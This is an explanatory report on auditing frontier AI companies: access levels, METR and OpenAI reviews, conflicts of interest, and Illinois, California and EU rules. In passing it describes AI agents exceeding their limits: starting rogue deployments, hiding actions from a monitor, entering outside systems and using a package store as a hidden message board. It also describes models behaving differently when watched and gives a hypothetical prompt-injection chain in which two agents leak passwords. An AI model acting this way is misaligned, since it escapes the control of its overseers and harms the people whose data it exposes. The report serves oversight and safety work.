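Companies can also fix real problems at this stage, which makes the auditor's final report look milder than its first draft. After Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review but listed them in an appendix, so readers can see what Anthropic's earlier version lacked.

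In the final report, the auditor states the scope, the conclusions and the reasons for them, how confident it is, and what it could not examine. If the company refused access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The board gets the full report, and a shorter version is usually published. An auditor who has seen both can tell readers whether the missing parts matter. METR did this for the five passages that Anthropic removed from its Opus 4.6 report, and found the removals reasonable on the whole.

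Finally, the report states when its findings stop applying. Larkfield's result applies to one version of the agent, one version of the monitor and one set of permissions, so the report should name all three and list the changes that would require a new test.

### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. Auditors often get additional access, such as to earlier versions of the model, its chain of thought or a setting that switches off filters. A version without safeguards is especially useful because it rarely refuses dangerous tasks, so the auditor seldom has to decide whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure.

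Black-box tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it isn't, because the auditor may not have found the right prompt or the model may be holding back. A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. When the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who sees only outputs would struggle to rule them out.

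Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or train a copy of the model. Suppose Larkfield's model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor trains a copy on a few dozen worked solutions, and the copy then completes 70 percent of a different, equally hard set. A model is unlikely to learn that much from so few examples, so the original could probably already do many of those tasks.

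White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. An auditor could search the data for examples that taught the model to hide its abilities, or study how the model arrives at an answer. But an auditor who can see every weight may still not understand what the model will do. White-box access also creates the greatest risk of leaks. Companies can reduce that risk by having auditors work on site with company laptops, or by dividing the most sensitive material among several people.

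All three terms describe access to the model, but an auditor also needs access to the company. An auditor who can inspect every weight but can't speak to staff will not learn whether anyone responds to the monitor's alarms.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees unusually broad access of both kinds. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture, so even this arrangement falls short of white-box access as Brundage and colleagues define it.

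### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how much trust its conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can find or miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Finds obvious dangers and basic failures; misses hidden abilities and any deliberate concealment | Available |
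| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; samples of logs; safety cases; staff from several departments | Repeats some company tests; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Finds sloppiness and cherry-picked results; misses problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Finds most concealment and large secret training runs; misses tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
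| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Finds deliberate deception, including small secret training runs; misses entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The audit levels differ mainly in whether they can detect fraud as well as error. If Larkfield's staff had forgotten to mention a second model, an AAL-2 auditor might come across it in a log or an interview. If managers were hiding the model and had told staff not to discuss it, that auditor would probably miss it. An AAL-3 auditor could look for computing use that the company's declared projects don't explain. An AAL-4 audit would also have to work if Larkfield had falsified its computing records, so it relies partly on cryptography and hardware checks.

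Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A company can count as a large developer under state law at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 percent of that. For companies of that size, money is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy or a lack of qualified auditors.

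The table describes what each level should be able to find, based largely on experience in other industries. It does not report measured detection rates. One way to get them would be to plant errors in a willing company's records and count how many an AAL-2 team found.

### What the completed reviews have found

The dates in the readiness column are almost a year old, so later reviews better show what auditors can do now. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has not assigned its later reviews a level, so placing them on the scale takes some judgement.

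The most ambitious is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested each company's most capable internal models at the time and asked how the company used and monitored its agents. It wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

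In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports their findings, including a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

| Review | Time | Access | Main finding | Gaps the reviewers acknowledged |
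|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 10 weeks in 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written and spoken answers | Risk of catastrophic sabotage is low | Only one interview to check written answers; no direct check of computing estimates |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | About three weeks in early 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | Anthropic could veto publication |
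| METR on four companies | One-month assessment window in early 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought, private information on AI use | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Companies could withdraw silently or remove private information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times | Three weeks in summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Several weaknesses in the monitoring system | No check of OpenAI's repairs; only a broad public summary |

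The work at OpenAI suggests that the kind of access can matter more than the length of a review. Two researchers who could read the code found new weaknesses within three weeks. A longer review of OpenAI's written description of the system might have missed them, because a description explains how its writers think the system works. An audit should also establish whether the company has fixed the weaknesses found. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

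An outside reviewer can still find weak evidence by reading carefully. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could become a replacement within three months. METR noticed in Anthropic's system card that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell whether the five had misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their answers.

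METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR says it would otherwise have been less confident. An auditor doing a similar review before a model's release would not have this evidence, and should therefore probably reach a more cautious conclusion.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument relies substantially on private evidence, including internal test suites. METR (2026) promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's public version materially affected METR's opinions. This promise protects readers from a report that changes after the reviewer approves it, but they still have to trust METR about the private evidence.

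The four-company report has a different weakness. Readers can't rule out that another company joined the pilot, disliked what METR found and left, because any company could leave without explanation before approving the use of its private information. METR stands by its conclusions, but it also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

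This report's scope goes beyond AAL-1 because it covers whole companies and models that the public can't use. But its one-month window is shorter than the several months that AAL-2 requires, and METR's summary does not mention repeating the companies' own tests. AAL-2 therefore seems achievable, but none of these reviews clearly meets it.

Newer arrangements may get closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR's team inside Anthropic will publish its risk assessments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for audit pilots at AVERI, a new research institute that promotes audits of frontier AI.

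### How an audit can be right about a product and wrong about the company

Suppose Larkfield improves its monitor, and the auditor correctly finds that the monitor now catches 95 percent of the coding agent's attempts to get around its permissions. Customers may conclude that Larkfield has its agents under control. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen, and all four could occur at Larkfield at once.

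The auditor may have examined only one of a company's many models. Larkfield's engineers also use a stronger, unreleased model that can change the company's code, and the monitor covers only a tenth of its sessions. Such partial coverage is realistic. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 percent to closer to 100 percent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every model in use and state which ones it did not examine.

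Settings can also change after the audit. Two weeks later, Larkfield lets the coding agent send email. Staff are tired of false alarms, so they also make the monitor less sensitive, and it now catches only 80 percent of attempts. The agent's weights haven't changed, so checking that Larkfield still uses the audited model would not reveal either change. The auditor would also have to compare the permissions and the monitor's settings.

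Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Larkfield sells a research agent that can browse the web but can't read private files. The coding agent can read private files but, in this customer's set-up, has no email or web access. The customer gives both agents a shared folder. A malicious web page prompts the research agent to leave a note there asking for passwords. The coding agent replies with the passwords, and the research agent posts them online. Each agent uses only its own permissions, so a monitor that looks for attempts to get around permissions would not detect the attack.

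The obvious remedy is to test agents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by NPR, says results also become harder to interpret when tests involve several agents instead of one model, because more things can affect the outcome. Auditors will have to focus on the combinations that customers use most or that could do the most damage.

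Finally, a company can protect its product well but leave its own systems poorly secured. Larkfield's customers log in securely and can make only a limited number of requests, but the model's weights are on a server that dozens of contractors can reach with a shared password. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any monitor, so the 95 percent figure would not apply to the stolen copy. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft. If a separate firm checks Larkfield's computer security, the lead auditor needs to see that firm's results.

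These errors are a good reason to audit whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues propose. But a broad conclusion such as "Larkfield manages its risks well" is harder to test than a precise one about its monitor. A useful report would state precise findings and then list the models, settings and systems they do not apply to.

### Keeping the findings up to date

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but with a yearly audit, Larkfield's weakened monitor would go unnoticed for months. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would track settings and model behaviour continuously.

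At Larkfield, a program could compare the live settings with the audited ones every hour and run 200 test attempts every night. If it found an important change, a public certificate would switch to "under review" until the auditor had looked into it. The program would catch the new email permission and the less sensitive monitor, but it would miss the shared password and the unreleased model because nobody had set it up to look for them.

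Automated checks also raise false alarms. Even if the monitor still caught 95 percent of attempts, chance alone would push the nightly result below 93 percent about 28 times a year. Larkfield could set the alarm at 90 percent instead and get a false alarm roughly once every two years. But if the monitor's true rate then fell to 92 percent, the program would typically take several nights to detect the drop. Running more tests each night would reduce both problems but would take more computing power.

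Human reviews take more time. If Larkfield changed a relevant setting three times a week and each review took two days, the reviews would take 312 working days a year, more than one full-time auditor could work. The auditor and the company therefore need to agree in advance on which changes require a human review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. New tools and weaker filters seem like good candidates for review, since either can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

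Incidents are an easier trigger to recognise, but a review that starts after one can only help prevent the next. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, which had already helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems. METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The Hugging Face investigation did not examine those conditions.

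Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within a company and have nearly the same access as its employees. They can help catch problems that nobody thought to program a check for. An evaluator at Larkfield might hear about the unreleased model over lunch, or notice contractors sharing a password. Brundage and colleagues compare this arrangement to the supervision of major banks and nuclear power plants in the United States. But six people can't watch everything a company like Anthropic does, and Chiodo worries that auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them.

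## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

Auditors also have a practical reason to go easy on a frontier developer, because they need it to hire them again, or at least to give them access again. The company usually chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor can see, and it may also pay for the audit.

Suppose Larkfield pays its auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report makes Larkfield 30 percentage points more likely to switch auditors, honesty costs the auditor about $1.2 million in expected fees. The auditor could protect that money without lying by agreeing to a narrower scope, calling a serious weakness moderate, or waiting for Larkfield to fix a problem and then leaving it out of the report.

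Refusing AI companies' money removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest, because the auditor still depends on those companies for access. METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But a company that dislikes METR's report can invite someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, even if nobody tells them, that they give something up in return for privileged access.

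The Hugging Face investigation shows how this can affect a careful evaluator. METR's and Redwood's researchers worried about discouraging other companies. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters, though they say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) estimates how much this kind of conflict matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution.

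The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned one at random, auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent teams repeated a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

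These effects are large, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeated measurements. The repeated measurements alone should be a strong deterrent, because an auditor who falsified ten readings would have about an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10).

Pollution is also easier to check than AI. A second team can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two honest auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer. The lesson from Gujarat probably applies best to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as how many tests a company ran, which model it tested and whether the sandbox had a route to the internet.

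### Reducing the conflict

A government could collect audit fees from all large developers and pay the auditors from a common pool. If the developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.01 percent levy would raise $10 million a year, enough for up to ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate. They do not choose one payment model, but they want researchers to explore alternatives urgently.

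A levy does little if the company still picks the auditor, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has to please the company. The state would therefore also have to assign auditors. But a government could then send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked and a friendly one to a company it favoured. A random draw from a list of qualified firms would reduce that risk, but few organisations can audit a frontier developer today, and a draw might assign a firm that specialises in biology to an audit of network security. An assigned auditor would also need a legal right to see records and interview staff, or the company could refuse to cooperate.

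Cooling-off periods restrict people who move between AI companies and auditors. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that an evaluator can't write a favorable report and soon after start a well-paid job at the company. But nearly everyone who understands frontier models well has worked at a frontier developer, so a long ban would exclude many of the best candidates. It seems better to bar people only from auditing work they were personally responsible for.

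Companies have also considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would make evaluators more dependent on one client. Anthropic uses a milder restriction. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team there works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. But a team that can't talk to its colleagues may be unable to warn them about a weakness that several developers share.

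The right to publish is probably the cheapest protection for evaluators' independence, but companies have supported it more readily in public statements than in contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. On October 5 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports. Ten days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. An evaluator with less standing might have had to accept the earlier terms.

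Even a generous contract has to protect some secrets, and those secrets may include the evidence for a risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor, but they might also explain why the company's agents cheat. An auditor should at least be able to tell readers when a redaction has weakened the case for a conclusion.

### A supervisor for the auditors

Accreditation establishes that an auditor is competent before it starts work. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit computer security but not biological risk. An accredited firm can still do a poor job for a client it wants to keep, so somebody has to check its work afterwards.

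American accounting already has such a supervisor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects samples of their audits and can fine or ban firms. Listed companies and brokers fund most of its budget through a fee.

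The audit oversight board looks for the effects of the conflict of interest, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. It deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the figure suggests that a supervisor has plenty to do even in a mature profession.

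Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for frontier AI. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its job would be harder than that of the accounting board, which can check audits against detailed accounting rules. A sensible first step would be to have a second team repeat a random part of each audit, as in Gujarat.

### What Illinois and California require

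Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Under one of them, AB 1405, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered audit after January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

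Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who ran Larkfield's monitor until June couldn't audit it that December. As Mondaq describes it, this restriction doesn't cover people who leave an auditor to join a company.

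Each report must state its limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and a future supervisor could use these files to recheck old audits. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. To register, an auditor mostly just files information about its business, qualifications and procedures, so registration doesn't show customers that the auditor is skilled.

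SB 813 adds a voluntary grade above this, the independent verification organization (IVO). To become an IVO, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. It must then report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that could affect its independence.

An audit under SB 813 could help a company defend itself in a lawsuit over harm caused by its model. The law makes having had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, but also to look for lenient auditors. Courts could discourage that by giving little weight to audits in which the auditor had a narrow scope or restricted access.

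The California Governor's Executive Order N-9-26 brought the work forward. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and carry out a second set of duties by December 1, 2027. Mondaq's summary dates the auditor registry to May 1 in one place and December 1 in another, but the order supports December 1.

The order also asked officials to consider whether California should require large developers to host IVOs in their laboratories, have IVOs verify their safety documents and build a "kill switch" for frontier models. An IVO would regularly check that the switch worked. If California adopted these ideas, evaluators' access would depend much less on the company's goodwill.

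### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has four layers: technical controls on the company's models, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the safety work, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies agreed with the administration on December 3.

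| Date | Source of the duty | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | White House accord | Each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | White House accord | Minimum internal standards for the controls are in place; companies aim to hold the board committee's meeting |
| May 1, 2027 | California SB 813 | The state publishes criteria for IVOs |
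| December 1, 2027 | California AB 1405 | The state opens its registry of auditors |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits become compulsory for large developers |
| January 1, 2029 | California AB 1405 | Unregistered auditors can no longer sell covered audits |

According to CNA, the controls should monitor models' alignment and make sure the models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. That would address what happened at Hugging Face. But Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a friendly auditor on December 31, without giving the auditor access to anything important.

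Four layers also offer less protection than they seem to if each one relies on the one below. If the internal team writes a summary, the auditor reviews only that summary, and the board committee reads only the auditor's conclusion, a mistake by the internal team could pass through every layer. To prevent this, the auditor needs its own access to the logs, and the committee should be able to speak to the auditor without managers present.

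### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access, on quite different terms. Anthropic says it aims for its evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues. The company generally withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will try to share them when the stakes justify it.

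ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the separate tasks of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

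| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and tools, which differ by assessor |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of full reports |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, agreed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
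| Publication and delay | METR publishes without approval | Assessors publish after redaction; OpenAI wants time to fix problems first |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | The same for METR; unclear for the others |
| Closest assurance level | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 | AAL-1 to AAL-2, on narrow questions |

The last row is a judgement, since the levels describe audits and most of this work has only begun. METR's role at Anthropic resembles AAL-3 because METR is there continuously and has a broad view of the company, but it lacks the white-box access that level requires. Apollo's six people will have four months and deep access to training records, which is enough for AAL-2 on the claims they are testing but not for the company as a whole. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

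The delay in OpenAI's terms comes from the principles it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Giving a company time to repair a weakness is reasonable when criminals could exploit it. A fixed limit would help, because otherwise a company could delay publication of an embarrassing finding by repairing the weakness slowly.

The two companies differ most in their rules on talking to staff. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week in May. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If nobody kept the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to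 confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

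Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of its scope. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Its agreements with assessors are still much better than nothing. Apollo can test specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

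Anthropic also gives METR better terms than it gives other evaluators. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on this deal, but it would still have a reason not to upset Anthropic. There is a similar question about Goodfire's independence from OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator should disclose such talks in its report, even if they didn't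 lead to a deal.

The comparison with bank supervision, which Anthropic also draws, has an important limit because a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't replace the examiner or end the examination. METR has no such protection if Anthropic decides to replace it or end its work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need employees to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made some less willing to do so. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

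KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers the firings of Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

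OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all repeatedly broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said they had never fired anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

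Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against people who work with its critics. Whichever account is right, employees may worry about answering an evaluator's questions. OpenAI could reduce that worry by giving staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators. Whistleblower laws may offer little help, since they mainly protect reports to officials or managers, not everyday conversations with a private evaluator.

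### A small group of evaluators

As of August 2026, METR had about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's share of the Accenture project alone is about 14 times as much. The gap in staff is similarly large. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic and six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI, while more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July.

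A small team can still find important problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the accord's six companies all need an auditor by the end of December. If each wanted a team of six, that would take 36 people with rare skills, and the companies can usually offer those people more money than auditors can. An auditor that can't replace its staff is also in a weak position to argue with a client.

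### Objections to compulsory audits

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has long warned against fragmented state rules on AI. Under such rules, a developer could have to pay several auditors to answer nearly the same question in different formats. California's SB 813 reduces this risk by requiring the state to accept audits that met substantially similar requirements elsewhere. An Illinois audit might therefore count in California after a check for gaps. A single federal standard would be simpler, but the accord doesn't provide one. Without any standard, audit terms can vary even within one company, as they did when OpenAI gave four assessors four different sets of terms.

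Others distrust the people who warn about AI risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture regulators. Critics can extend the same suspicion to evaluators, many of whom presumably chose this work because they fear losing control of AI. This is a fair concern and a good reason to include auditors with different views and make them choose their tests in advance. But METR's record doesn't look alarmist, since it agreed in both of its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports that the risk was low.

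Doubts about the science are harder to answer, and some evaluators share them. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies seldom make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to pass them.

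Her objection applies much more to an overall verdict that a company is safe than to narrower findings. An auditor can already establish whether a monitor was running or whether a company left failed tests out of its report. But a law that required auditors to certify that a model was "safe" would, for now, mostly produce confident guesses. If auditors published the evidence behind their broader judgements, other researchers could challenge it and better standards might emerge.

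Compulsory audits could also favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost at least $300,000, which is 1.5 percent of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million. California's approach could still put small companies at a disadvantage, because a rival that can afford an audit may get some protection in court. Funding audits through a levy on revenue would make them affordable for smaller developers.

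## Regulators' own powers to demand information and test models

A private evaluator usually needs a company's permission to examine its models, but a government can legally require access. The EU has done this for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test these models, demand information from the companies that provide them, and keep the models off the European market. Its AI Office does most of this work. The UK and the US also have government testers, but companies cooperate with them voluntarily.

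### Demanding information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act already requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check whether it complies. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, doesn't require officials to suspect a violation first. They must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information they want, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Before sending a request, they can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

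Article 91 has no procedure for objecting to a request. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let a company ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline. The company can also identify trade secrets, which limits who else may see them, but it doesn't seem to be able to refuse to answer because the information is secret. A company that considered a request unlawful would probably have to challenge it in the EU's courts.

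The main weakness of this power is that officials have to know what to ask. If they had asked OpenAI in June 2026 for a list of security breaches, OpenAI could honestly have left out the agents that were using its package store as a message board, because its staff did not yet see this as a breach. Officials would have been more likely to learn of the message board if they had asked for every case in which an agent used a system for something other than its task.

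### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but this can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had already sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which she published that weekend, according to *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026).

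According to Mondaq, the Office's questions about safety and security covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor them after release. Mätzler adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk received further questions about their extra duties.

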